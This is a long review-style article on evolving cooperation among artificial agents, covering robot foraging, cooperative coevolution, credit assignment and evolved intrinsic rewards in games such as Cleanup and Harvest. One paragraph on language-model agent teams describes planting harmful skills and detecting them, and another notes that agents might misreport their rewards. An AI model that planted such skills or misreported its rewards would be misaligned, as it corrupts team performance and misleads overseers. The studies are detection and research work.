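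A different task gave a similar contrast between clones and unrelated robots. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes simulations of 100 robots without memory that foraged in pairs. After 500 generations, robots paired with clones of themselves helped often in all ten runs. Robots paired with random partners helped less than robots unable to see their partner would have helped by chance, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

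Some of these results hold outside the simulator. Floreano and colleagues repeated the signalling experiment with physical robots, though with only one evolutionary run per procedure. Waibel (2007), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Artificial Ants*, reports that controllers evolved in simulation also worked in teams of physical robots. These results show that the controllers do not depend entirely on quirks of the simulator. They are much weaker evidence about animals, whose groups form, mix and split without anyone assigning the members.

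All three foraging tasks also involved only one job. If a team needs its members to do different things, ten copies of one simple controller may be a disadvantage, and Waibel and colleagues recommend clone teams only for tasks that don't benefit from specialisation.

### Individual and team objectives together

Specialisation does help predators catch prey that always runs away. Rollins and Schrum (2017), in *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, evolved teams of three predators to catch two prey on a grid whose opposite edges join up, so the prey cannot be cornered. If all three predators chase the prey, they usually follow them round the grid without catching them. Successful teams have a blocker, which stays in the prey's path while the others drive the prey towards it.

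A predator could be selected for its own results, for its team's results or for both. The individual objectives were the number of prey the predator caught and its distance from each prey at the end. The team objectives were the team's total catch and the average distance of all three predators from each prey. To combine objectives, the algorithm ranked one predator above another only if it did at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. This avoids deciding how many of a predator's own catches are worth one catch by its team. But one predator outranks another less often as the number of objectives grows, and selection on both levels used six objectives instead of three.

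In 30 runs per condition with ordinary networks, team objectives alone produced the fewest catches. Individual objectives alone and the two combined did much better, and almost equally well. Rollins, in a poster on the same task (*Selection Pressures in Evolutionary Computation*), reports that the combination did best, but with only ten runs per condition. The larger experiment supports the more modest conclusion that adding individual objectives made up most of the shortfall from using team objectives alone.

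Rollins and Schrum suspect the team's distance score caused the problem. Suppose two predators are 4 squares from the prey and a blocker waits 40 squares away, so the average distance is 16. If the blocker joined the chase and got within 4 squares too, the average would drop to 4, although the prey would be harder to catch. With individual objectives, the blocker's distance counted only against the blocker. Each place in the team also had its own population, so a blocker competed only with other candidates for its place.

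The gap closed when each network had two sets of outputs and could switch between them. Predators then used one set to chase and the other to block or herd, and caught nearly all the prey under every kind of selection. Team selection had therefore failed because of the combination of a misleading score and networks that could not easily switch roles. Team selection can also copy weak robots that belong to good teams, a separate problem that Rollins and Schrum reduced by testing every predator in ten randomly chosen teams.

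### Two levels in a simulated flock

A designer can let each level of selection change a different part of the agent, instead of combining two scores for the same genome. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026) did this in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, using flocking agents that need a steady supply of resources to survive.

Moving uses up an agent's resources. An agent gains resources by grazing, which means moving more slowly than the group's average, and the slower it moves, the more it gains. When two agents overlap, some resources pass automatically from the richer one to the poorer one.

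Selection between individuals runs continuously inside each group of up to 50 agents. An agent that keeps its resources above a threshold for long enough produces a mutated copy of itself, and one that stays below a lower threshold dies. These mutations affect only the connections inside the agent's own neural network. All agents in a group share the rest of the controller and a small network that generates the mutations.

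Selection between groups acted only on these shared parts. In each of 2,000 generations, an optimisation algorithm compared 50 groups by their total gain from grazing minus losses, with a small bonus for groups whose members lived long, then generated new shared parts based on the best groups. Every group started with five agents whose individual connections were random, so the changes that individual selection made in one group disappeared when its run ended. Selfish mutants therefore could not accumulate across generations of groups, whereas they could in mixed haystacks.

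Groups evolved to get resources from both grazing and exchange. Agents switched between living mainly on one and mainly on the other, while the share of the group in each role stayed roughly constant. Exchange also became more common over the generations, although it did not count towards the group's score.

Part of this division of roles follows from the grazing rule, which lets a group take in resources only while its members move at different speeds. If two agents move at speeds 2 and 4, the average is 3 and the slower one can graze, but if both move at 2, neither gains anything. The exchange role is not altruistic either, since an agent in that role lives on what richer neighbours lose when they overlap with it.

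When Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the evolved mutation network with random noise, groups gained resources only slightly more slowly. When they also replaced the shared controller with a random one, the groups gained almost nothing. Most of the performance therefore came from the shared controller, which selection between groups had tuned. They did not test that controller with selection between individuals switched off, so it is unclear how much competition within the groups contributed.

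## Assigning fitness in cooperative coevolution

Rollins and Schrum used cooperative coevolution to evolve their predator teams, with a separate population for each place in the team. Potter and De Jong first proposed the method in 1994. In *Cooperative Coevolution*, they describe the populations as cooperating species that evolve to improve the whole ecosystem.

The agents in these tasks share one goal, a high team score, so they have no conflict of interest. Selection can still pick the wrong agents, because a team's score depends on all its members and is therefore a noisy measure of each member's contribution.

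### One population per role

Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, give a typical version of the loop:

1. For each role in the team, the program creates a population of *k* random neural networks.
2. Each network produces one mutated copy, which makes 2*k* candidates for each role.
3. The program draws one candidate at random from every population to form a team, and repeats this until it has 2*k* teams.
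4. Each team attempts the task, and every member receives a fitness based on the result.
5. Within each population, the program keeps *k* candidates, mostly those with the highest fitness, and returns to step 2.

Candidates for different roles never interbreed, so a good blocker cannot lose its skills by exchanging genes with a chaser, and each population searches for only one part of the solution. But the program tests very few of the possible teams. Ten populations of 200 networks could form about 10²³ different teams, and the loop above tries 400 per generation.

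Designers can also update the populations in turn and test each candidate with the current best member of every other population. *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (Luke, Sullivan and Abidi, 2011) compared many such arrangements and found that updating all populations in parallel tended to work better than updating them in turn.

### The climbing game

The choice of collaborators also determines what fitness means. In the climbing game, two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. The rows show one agent's action and the columns its partner's:

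| | Partner's first action | Partner's second action | Partner's third action | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
| Second action | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 | 7 |
| Third action | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |

Suppose each action is equally common among the partners. If fitness is the average over partners, the third action scores highest, although it can never produce more than 5. If fitness is the result with the best partner, the first action scores highest, and both agents can reach 11.

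Researchers call the first outcome relative overgeneralisation, meaning that selection favours parts that work well with many partners over the parts of the best team. The partner's population has the same problem, since its third action also has the highest average.

The populations may improve from there, but not as far as the best payoff, 11. When both agents play the third action, one of them can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to the second, and the other can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. To get from 7 to 11, both would have to switch to the first action at once, because a single switch lowers the payoff to −30. If partners play a mix of the first and second actions, the first action has the highest average payoff only when more than 73% of them already play it.

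*Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution* describes the same tendency in general terms. Each population adapts to the others in their current form, so the algorithm tends to settle in stable states whether or not these are the best solutions.

### Optimistic scoring and lenient learning

The usual remedy is to give good partnerships more weight than bad ones. In *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2003) based fitness partly on a candidate's results with its current partners and partly on an estimate of its result with ideal ones. They concluded that this bias helped on some problems.

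The problem determines how strong the bias must be. If fitness in the climbing game is a weighted mean of the last two columns, the first action wins only when the best result gets more than 57% of the weight. If the penalty for a mismatch were −300 instead of −30, the best result would need more than 94%. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, the same three researchers found that a bias fixed in advance was quite sensitive to several properties of the problem.

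Ideal partners are usually unknown, so the program must estimate the best result from a sample. It can test each candidate with several random partners and keep the highest score. With two partners per candidate, the first and third actions both average 2.8. With three, the first action averages 6.6 and the third 3.5. Sampling works less well when good partners are rare. If only 5% of partners play the first action, a candidate needs 45 random partners for a 90% chance of meeting at least one who does.

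This method is called lenient learning because it disregards failures that a candidate's teammates may have caused. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2005), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, observe that an agent's rewards depend on what its teammates currently do. Early in training most teammates are poor, so a low score is weak evidence against the agent. It becomes stronger evidence as the teammates improve.

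Leniency should therefore decrease over time. Another reason to reduce it is that it rewards luck. Suppose one candidate scores 10 in a tenth of its trials and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 6. If the program scores each candidate by the best of ten trials, the unreliable candidate has a 65% chance of winning, although its average score is 1.

Another remedy is an archive of useful partners from the current or earlier generations. A small archive reduces the number of evaluations, but choosing its members can take a lot of computation. According to *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023), one algorithm that keeps its archive as small as possible has an update time proportional to the cube of the archive's size, so doubling the size makes each update take eight times as long.

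### The difference evaluation

Optimistic scoring changes which partnerships count. The difference evaluation instead tries to remove the teammates' part of the score. For agent *i*, it is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)

Here *G*(*z*) is the team's score, and the other term is the score the team would have had without agent *i*, or with a default *c*ᵢ in its place.

Group A from the first section, with eight cooperators and two free-riders, makes a useful comparison. Let a non-contributor be the default:

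| | Own payoff | Team score | Difference evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 13 | 132 | +4 |
| Free-rider | 14 | 132 | 0 |

A program that selected members by their own payoff would favour free-riders. The team score gives all ten members the same fitness. The difference evaluation rewards a cooperator for the 4 units it adds to the total by creating 5 and giving up 1.

Averaged over many teams, the team score does favour cooperators, but it is noisy. If each of the other nine members contributes with probability one half, their choices give the team score a standard deviation of 6, which is more than the 4 units that depend on the candidate. In a team of 100, the standard deviation is about 20, and the program needs eleven times as many test teams for the same precision. The difference evaluation has no such noise in this game because the teammates' contributions cancel.

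The difference evaluation also never rewards an agent for a change that hurts its team. The counterfactual score does not depend on what agent *i* did, so any change in the agent's behaviour alters *D*ᵢ and *G* by the same amount. Scoring each agent on its own results does not guarantee this, even when all agents have the same goal. In Colby and Tumer's rover task, simulated vehicles observe scattered targets, and only the closest observation of each target counts. A target worth 10 gives the team 10 points if the nearest rover is at distance 1, and would give 2.5 if the nearest were at distance 2. If there were one rover at each distance and each received the value of its own observation, the farther one would get 2.5 for watching a target that its teammate already covers. The difference evaluation gives 7.5 to the nearer rover and 0 to the farther one.

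The default has to suit the task. Colby and Tumer's other task rewards agents for spreading out. The team score is the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour. Removing an agent always improves that score, so they instead replaced the agent with a default one whose distance was fixed at 1.0.

### What the counterfactual costs

If the program has to simulate every counterfactual, a team of 100 agents needs 100 extra runs. Colby and Tumer tested at least 50 such teams per generation, which would have required at least 5,000 extra runs. They avoided these runs by calculating the counterfactual scores from the positions the agents had already taken.

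This shortcut keeps the teammates' paths fixed. Rovers sense the nearest rover in each direction, so some would have moved differently if a teammate had been missing. The calculation therefore gives an agent no credit for steering others towards better targets.

Another way to avoid the runs, used in reinforcement learning, is to train a network, called a critic, to predict the team's results. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the predicted result of an agent's action with the result expected if the agent followed its usual policy and the other agents' actions stayed the same. It makes a separate comparison for each of the team's objectives. Predictions take much less computation than simulations, but if the critic predicts poorly, the credit it assigns will be inaccurate.

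### Team scores and difference scores compared

Colby and Tumer compared four scoring methods for teams of 10 to 100 agents:

- the team's score for every member;
- the difference evaluation;
- the difference evaluation with leniency, starting with ten teams per candidate and falling by one every 200 generations;
- the difference evaluation with a "hall of fame" of the best teams so far.

Under the last method, half of a candidate's fitness came from its own team. The other half was the change in the best recorded team's score when the candidate replaced the member with the same role.

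The difference evaluation raised team performance by up to 50% over the plain team score, and adding the hall of fame raised it by up to 75%. Across all experiments, the version with the hall of fame beat team scoring by 48.7% on average. The advantage grew with team size, as expected from the noise calculation above. Leniency made almost no difference to teams of 10 in the spreading task but helped teams of 100.

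These figures compare the methods after the same number of generations, not the same amount of computation. The lenient version initially tested ten times as many teams per generation, and the hall of fame also required extra scoring. Comparing the plain team score with the plain difference evaluation is fairer, because both used the same number of teams.

Colby and Tumer describe leniency and the difference evaluation as two ways to isolate an agent's contribution, but the climbing game shows that they are not interchangeable. With any given partner, the counterfactual term is the same for all three actions, so averaging the difference evaluation over partners ranks the actions exactly as averaging the team score does, and the third action still scores highest. The difference evaluation reduces noise from teammates, while leniency counteracts the preference for actions that suit many partners.

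The hall of fame cannot always find the best team either. If the best team so far plays the second action and earns 7, a candidate that plays the first action lowers its score to −30. The archive keeps a good team from being lost, but in such cases the search needs another method to find the best one.

### Targets that need several agents

The difference evaluation fails in another way when an agent's contribution depends on how many others take part. Suppose a target is worth 10 points, but only if at least three rovers observe it together:

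| Rovers at the target | Team score | Difference evaluation for each | Shapley value for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

The first two rovers to arrive get no credit, so selection does not favour going to the target until three happen to meet there. When four rovers are at the target, each appears useless because the other three would be enough.

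The Shapley value, from game theory, credits each agent with what it adds to the team's score, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. The agents' credits therefore always sum to the team's score. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) base their method on it in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* because they consider the usual schemes unreliable when agents depend strongly on one another. Calculating the value exactly requires considering every possible subset of the team. There are 1,024 subsets for ten agents and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, so large teams require approximations.

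The Shapley value still gives nothing to a lone rover. A designer can give the rover credit by adding imaginary partners instead of removing it. If two imaginary copies joined the rover, the team would score 10, and dividing this by the number of copies gives the rover a credit of 5. This rewards the rover for waiting in a useful place, but it may wait for partners that never come.

Other methods encourage agents to explore until they find the target together. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) adds exploration rewards in a rover task where the team reward comes only at the end of an episode. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a bonus to the fitness of a whole team when its members visit a wide range of positions. Without the bonus, a team that sits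 idle near one target can have the same score as a team that wanders close to several others, even if the second team needs fewer changes to succeed.

In one of Santos and colleagues' tasks, two rovers started beside low-value targets and could earn five times as much from targets behind a wall, but only by visiting them together. In the other, the more valuable targets required two rovers at once. The bonus raised average performance by 18% in the first task and 48% in the second. Santos and colleagues call these results preliminary and want more trials in more tasks. Too large a bonus would also reward rovers just for wandering.

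### Credit with several objectives

Santos and colleagues measured performance as hypervolume, which applies when a task has several objectives and no team is best at all of them. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the area covered by the rectangles from zero to each team's pair of scores. If one team scores 4 and 1 and another scores 2 and 3, the hypervolume is 8. Without the second team, it would be 4.

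*Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) extends the difference evaluation to this case. An agent's credit is the amount by which the hypervolume falls when a default behaviour replaces the agent's own. An agent can then earn credit for making a new compromise between objectives possible, even if its team is not the best on any single objective. The method improved performance by up to 20% in a rover task with rare rewards. In one example from that task, rovers using this credit found central targets that they all had to observe at the same time. They scored 19.5 and 16.5 on the two objectives, compared with 15.5 on both for a version without the new credit.

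Adding difference evaluations to an existing algorithm does not always help. Yliniemi and Tumer (2015), in *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment in NSGA-II Using Difference Evaluations*, tried them at different points in NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for optimizing several objectives at once. Difference evaluations made the median run better than the original algorithm's best run when used correctly, but could destroy performance when used at the wrong point.

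### Evolution combined with reinforcement learning

Evolution needs only one number per episode, so it can work with rewards that come at the end. Reinforcement learning can use the reward at every step, but may settle early on a mediocre strategy. Recent methods combine them by selecting whole teams in the outer loop and training individual agents in the inner loop.

*Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one such method. Each member of the population is a complete team, whose fitness is its total team reward. Teams with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. Every agent's experiences are also stored, and a learning algorithm uses them to improve the agents on their own local rewards, so even a team that leaves no offspring can provide useful training data. *Multi-Agent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning Based on Cooperative Games* (2025) also uses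 team rewards for evolution and individual rewards for learning, and reports that the combination performed better than either part alone.

Peng, Li and Hao (2025), in *Enhancing Graph-based Coordination with Evolutionary Algorithms for Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the parts of such a method separately. They trained a few teams side by side, periodically recombined the best ones, and used a network that represents agents as connected points to estimate each agent's contribution. In a simulation of 8 to 20 vehicles at an intersection, these proportions reached their destination:

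| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Evolution and the credit network | 0.90 |
| Credit network without evolution | 0.83 |
| Evolution without the credit network | 0.78 |
| QMIX, an established learning method | 0.72 |

Assigning credit better and selecting whole teams therefore each helped when the other was already in use, but together they slowed training. On a combat task from the video game StarCraft II, 400,000 training steps took 9,045 seconds with both, against 3,159 for QMIX. QMIX could have trained for almost three times as many steps in that time, so the success rates do not show which method is better for a fixed amount of computation.

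A program can also select agents for what they add to good teams without copying whole teams. In *Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning*, Dixit and Tumer (2026) train agents with different preferences between two objectives and form teams from them. They archive every agent that belongs to a team no other team beats on both objectives, and later teams can include these archived agents. An agent that scores poorly by its own preferences may therefore survive because a good team needs it.

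Dixit and Tumer tested this in a task where agents could collect one resource alone or a more valuable one together. Their method reached a hypervolume of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for a simpler combination of learning and evolution. Another method that selects teams in a similar way reached 0.61, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Membership of a good team is also only a rough measure of an agent's contribution, since a weak agent can enter the archive with strong teammates. They suggest more precise credit assignment as a next step.

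Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, show how much this can matter in teams of two language models, where one looks up evidence and the other uses it to answer a question. The models stay fixed, and only their written instructions, or skills, change. An earlier method credited a skill whenever the team succeeded while using it. Ma and colleagues instead run the same question four times with the same skills and look for the behaviour that separates successes from failures. When they planted harmful skills, their method identified all of them and restored performance to the level reached when starting without them. The earlier method misjudged two and ended with lower performance than it started with.

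The program tests each change to one agent's skills with the other agent's old skills before adopting it. This works like a difference evaluation in which the agent's previous version is the default. But the program adopts all the accepted changes together, so two changes that each worked with the old partner may work badly with each other.

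## Evolving reward functions for learning agents in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, unlike in cooperative coevolution, an agent that learns only from its own payoff tends to free-ride. A designer can keep the game's rules and give the agent a second reward to learn from. Researchers call this second reward intrinsic and the game's own payoff extrinsic.

Intrinsic rewards can be evolved. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes earlier work that searched for the reward function with the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. Working at the AI company DeepMind, Wang, Hughes and colleagues applied this idea to social dilemmas in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019).

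### Cleanup and Harvest

The experiments used two video games in which five players move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each player sees only a square of 15 by 15 cells around itself.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field and waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. Every episode starts with waste just above that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the river, which earns no reward. A player does better by staying among the apples while others clean, but if every player does this, no apples grow.

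Harvest requires restraint instead of work, because an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the chance of regrowth per step as 5% with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. An empty cell therefore refills after 20 steps on average in a dense patch and after 200 beside a single apple, while a patch that players strip completely never recovers.

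Players in both games can also fine one another. A fine takes 1 point from the player who imposes it and 50 from the target, so the group loses 51.

To check that the games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues compared the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in groups with different mixes of the two. For this test, they trained some agents that could not clean, or could not pick apples from sparse patches. Groups of cooperators did better than groups of defectors, but individuals could gain by defecting.

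Defecting brings an immediate gain but does harm later. Wang and colleagues' agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so an apple 100 steps away counted for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Such an agent has little reason to leave an apple on the tree to preserve the harvest at the end of the episode.

### Guilt and envy written by hand

Before anyone evolved a reward for these games, Hughes and colleagues had designed one. It came from a model in behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Player *i*, one of *N* players, learns from

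uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here *r* is the extrinsic reward, *e* is a running total of recent rewards in which older ones count for less, and the sums cover all the other players. The α term penalises a player for being behind, like envy, and the β term penalises it for being ahead, like guilt. The best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these settings, if one player's recent total is 10 and the other four have 2 each, the leader loses 0.4 points per step and each of the others loses 10.

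Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five players settled into cleaning. Envy had no such benefit there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious player could protect the apples by fining those who took too many, though the group lost a large part of its apples' value to fines. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to know which kind of dilemma the agents face. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce such preferences.

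### A reward network with fourteen numbers

Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with a reward network, a small neural network whose parameters evolve. Its inputs are running totals of each of the five players' recent rewards. At each step, the program multiplies each total by 0.975 and adds any new extrinsic reward, so an apple's contribution halves in about 27 steps. The player's own total always comes first, so the network can treat it differently from the others.

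The extra reward is

u = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

where *f* is the list of five totals. Each bracket adds up the totals with its own five weights, and the result counts only if it is positive. With ten weights *w*, two constants *b* and two output weights *v*, evolution has fourteen numbers to set.

Such a network could make cleaning worthwhile. Suppose it gives each player a reward of 0.01 per step for every point in anyone's running total. An apple stays in its collector's total for many steps, so after discounting it is worth about 0.3 to each player. An apple that a player collects itself is then worth about 1.3. If the player instead spends the time cleaning, and its teammates collect five extra apples as a result, it receives about 1.4.

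Wang and colleagues call this version retrospective because it uses rewards that players have already received. In a prospective version, the inputs were the future rewards that each player's neural network predicted for that player.

### Learning inside episodes, evolution across them

The main method trains two populations, one of 50 policies and one of reward networks. A policy is the network that turns what a player sees into actions. Training repeats these steps:

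1. The program draws five policies at random, and one reward network that all five players share.
2. The five play an episode, and at every step the reward network calculates an extra reward for each of them.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts each policy to increase the sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic rewards.
4. The program updates two kinds of fitness. A policy's fitness is its own extrinsic return, and a reward network's fitness is the total extrinsic return of all five players.
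5. Once they have trained for 4 million steps, poor policies can take over the weights of better ones, and poor reward networks those of better reward networks, with small random changes. (The next section covers the copying rules.)

Up to 500 episodes run at the same time. Fitness is a moving average in which each new episode has a weight of 0.1%, so it reflects roughly the last thousand episodes. One episode in a lucky group therefore hardly affects a network's chance of being copied.

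The extra reward influences learning but never counts towards fitness. If it did, a network could spread by giving large rewards whatever the players did. Instead, a network spreads only if the players who learn from it collect more apples or lose less to fines.

### Results

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained agents with no reward network and agents that each had their own. Each agent's network evolved together with its policy, and both depended on that agent's individual return.

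They also varied how they grouped the agents. Some groups were random. For others, they ranked agents by past cooperation and put those of similar rank together. In Cleanup, they measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, they treated an agent as cooperative if its return was below the group's average. The Harvest measure is crude, because an agent that is bad at finding apples also counts as cooperative.

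| Reward network | Grouping | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total near 0 | Total near 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | Same as above | Same as above |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| One per group | Random | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, the five players get a total of 400 if they all pick apples as fast as they can. Groups with a shared retrospective network did as well as both groups of cooperators with their own networks and agents with the hand-designed rule for inequality. The groups with a shared network did not need agents to be ranked by cooperativeness, which a designer may have no reliable way to measure.

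Grouping cooperators did not work without a reward network, even though it raises relatedness. This was probably because copied cooperators kept learning from their own apples and went back to free-riding, a change that the Price equation captures in its transmission term. A reward network changes what the agent learns, so the gain in cooperation can last.

The prospective version did better than having no reward network when players shared it, but it was less stable and generally scored lower than the retrospective one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its inputs, which are useless until the agents have learned to predict their own rewards.

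Fines explain part of the difference in Harvest. Agents with their own networks and agents with a prospective network fined one another more often than agents with a shared retrospective network. Eight fines reduced a group's total by 408 points, more than the whole harvest of a group without reward networks. A high total in this game therefore reflects infrequent fining as well as restraint in picking. The groups with the shared retrospective network also divided their rewards very equally in Harvest. Rewards were less equal in Cleanup, where a group can do well while some members clean and others eat.

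The published error bands show variation among the agents in a population, not among independent runs of the whole experiment, so they give little indication of how often a new run would produce the same result.

### What the networks rewarded

Wang and colleagues found that, after 150 million training steps, the evolved retrospective networks' weights on the five players' rewards were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Players met at random and had no fixed place in the list, so treating one teammate differently from another had little benefit.

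The output weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two evolved to nearly zero, which left a network with only one working part. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple preference for other players to be rewarded. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, and the constants showed a similar pattern.

Opposite signs allow the extra reward to change direction. For example, a network could reward players for their teammates' apples up to a certain total and penalize them for any above it. That would suit a game in which very high current rewards mean that the apples are running out. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to prevent over-picking, but they did not test this explanation, for instance by giving Harvest players a network from Cleanup.

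### Sharing a network and scoring the group

Shared networks succeeded in random groups where individual networks failed, but the two conditions differ in more than one way. In the successful condition all five players had the same network, and the program scored it on the group's total instead of one carrier's return. The networks also evolved in a population of their own instead of together with particular policies. Leaving that last change aside, there are four possible combinations for random groups, and Wang and colleagues tested two:

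| | Scored on its carriers' own returns | Scored on the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| A different network for each player | Failed in Cleanup | Not tested |
| One network for all five players | Not tested | Succeeded |

The likely result in the lower left cell follows from simple arithmetic. A group's total return is always five times its members' average, so if all five members carry the same network, ranking networks by their carriers' average return gives the same order as ranking them by the group's total. Once players share a network, the group score therefore adds nothing, provided the program does not judge a network by its most successful carrier alone. Under the same condition, the level of selection made no difference to robot teams of clones. Like the clones, the reward networks in a group have a relatedness of 1, whatever the players' policies are.

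The upper right cell might have produced cooperation too. Suppose a network leads the agent carrying it to clean, so that the agent collects 20 fewer apples and its four teammates collect 100 more between them. The network's score falls by 20 if it is based on that agent's return, but rises by 80 if it is based on the group's total. The teammates' networks would also get credit for the group's gain, as in mixed robot teams under team selection, but those teams still evolved to push the large tokens.

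So sharing, group scoring or both could explain the result. In the condition with grouped cooperators, the program scored each network on its own carrier's return and the groups still succeeded, so a group score is not always necessary. But the program in that condition grouped agents by behaviour rather than by network, so it tests sharing only indirectly.

The separate population may also have mattered. A network that stays paired with one policy can adapt to that policy's behavior, while a shared network has to work with whichever five policies it is assigned to. Wang and colleagues expected the separate population to produce more general networks and to let evolution try more of them. Testing networks that evolved in their own population but were each used by only one agent per group would have shown how much the separation helped.

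The program continued to copy policies according to their own returns throughout. A policy that cleans scores lower than one that stays in the field, so copying favoured free-riders. The players had to learn from the shared reward to clean despite this selection.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the standard form of multilevel selection, because policies are constantly paired with different reward networks. The groups also last for only one episode and, unlike Wade's groups of beetles, do not produce new groups. Wang and colleagues compare a reward network to a plasmid, a piece of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, or to a cultural norm that spreads because groups that adopt it do well.

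Their agents also had perfect knowledge of one another's rewards. This is easy to arrange when one program runs all the players, but it would be much harder with robots or software from different owners, who might have reasons to misreport them. Wang and colleagues suggested that later work add noise and deception.

### Successors up to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, or a version that separates sharing from group scoring. Other researchers still evolve reward functions, but often for different purposes. In *EvoNav* (2026), for example, a language model writes code for reward functions for robot navigation, and the program keeps and varies the better ones.

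In the closest successor, *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022), Yaman, Leibo and colleagues evolved a system of rewards and punishments that players impose on one another. Players learn by trial and error which role to take, and some necessary roles have low payoffs. A table sets how much a player in one role rewards or punishes a player in another. In each round the program changes the table at random and keeps the change if fitness improves. Fitness is the group's average payoff minus a penalty for each rule in the table, and the penalty favours simple norms.

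The evolved norms moved money towards the useful but badly paid roles, and groups that used them earned more than groups of purely selfish or purely altruistic individuals. But again, everyone in a group shares the same norm, which the program scores on the group's payoff. The individuals cannot refuse to impose a sanction, and the program simulates only one group. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume conditions in which group selection outweighs individual selection.

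Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, kept sharing fixed and varied the score. A language model wrote one program to control all ten players in a version of Cleanup, and a second model kept revising the first one's instructions and tools. It kept a revision if it raised either the group's total reward or the return of the worst-off player. With the better of the two program-writing models, the results were:

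| | Scored on total reward | Scored on the worst-off player |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward per step | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| Equality (1 = all players equal) | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The choice of score hardly affected how much this group collected, but it determined who did the cleaning. Every run scored on the worst-off player introduced an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota for cleaning duty, and no other run did. Gallego points out that giving all players the same program removes the individual temptation to free-ride, so this is a coordination problem and no longer a true dilemma.

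At the other extreme, rewards can evolve without sharing or a group score. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated prey that inherit the weights of their reward function from a parent but learn their behaviour from scratch. Each animal reproduces or dies according to its own energy. In most of the five standard runs, prey evolved a positive reward for seeing other prey, which led them to gather in groups. When the researchers replaced the predators with stationary pits, that reward became negative in every run.

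This is consistent with the failure of individual networks in Cleanup. Joining a group can protect the animal that joins, so a preference for company can spread through individual selection. Cleaning a river for others leaves an agent worse off, because it gets no comparable benefit in return.

Agents can also share only part of each other's reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a string of artificial genes and a reward equal to its own payoff plus the other player's payoff times the proportion of genes they share. In one experiment, 64 agents, each with six genes, played a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. They learned to cooperate with opponents that shared more than a proportion *c*/*b* of their genes, which looks like Hamilton's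 rule.

However, the similarity measure is not biological relatedness. Each gene had two variants, so any two agents shared half their genes on average. An agent would therefore help an average stranger whenever *b* was more than twice *c*. Relatedness to an average stranger is zero, so natural selection would not favour that help. Rosseau and colleagues designed this reward by hand, so the experiment shows how agents behave once they have it, not whether it would evolve.

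In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), each agent learns how much reward to give the others for their actions, without any selection. In a small game, one player can leave through a door and earn 10 points, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1 point. If the first player gives the second 2 points for pulling the lever, the second gains 1 point overall and the first still gains 8.

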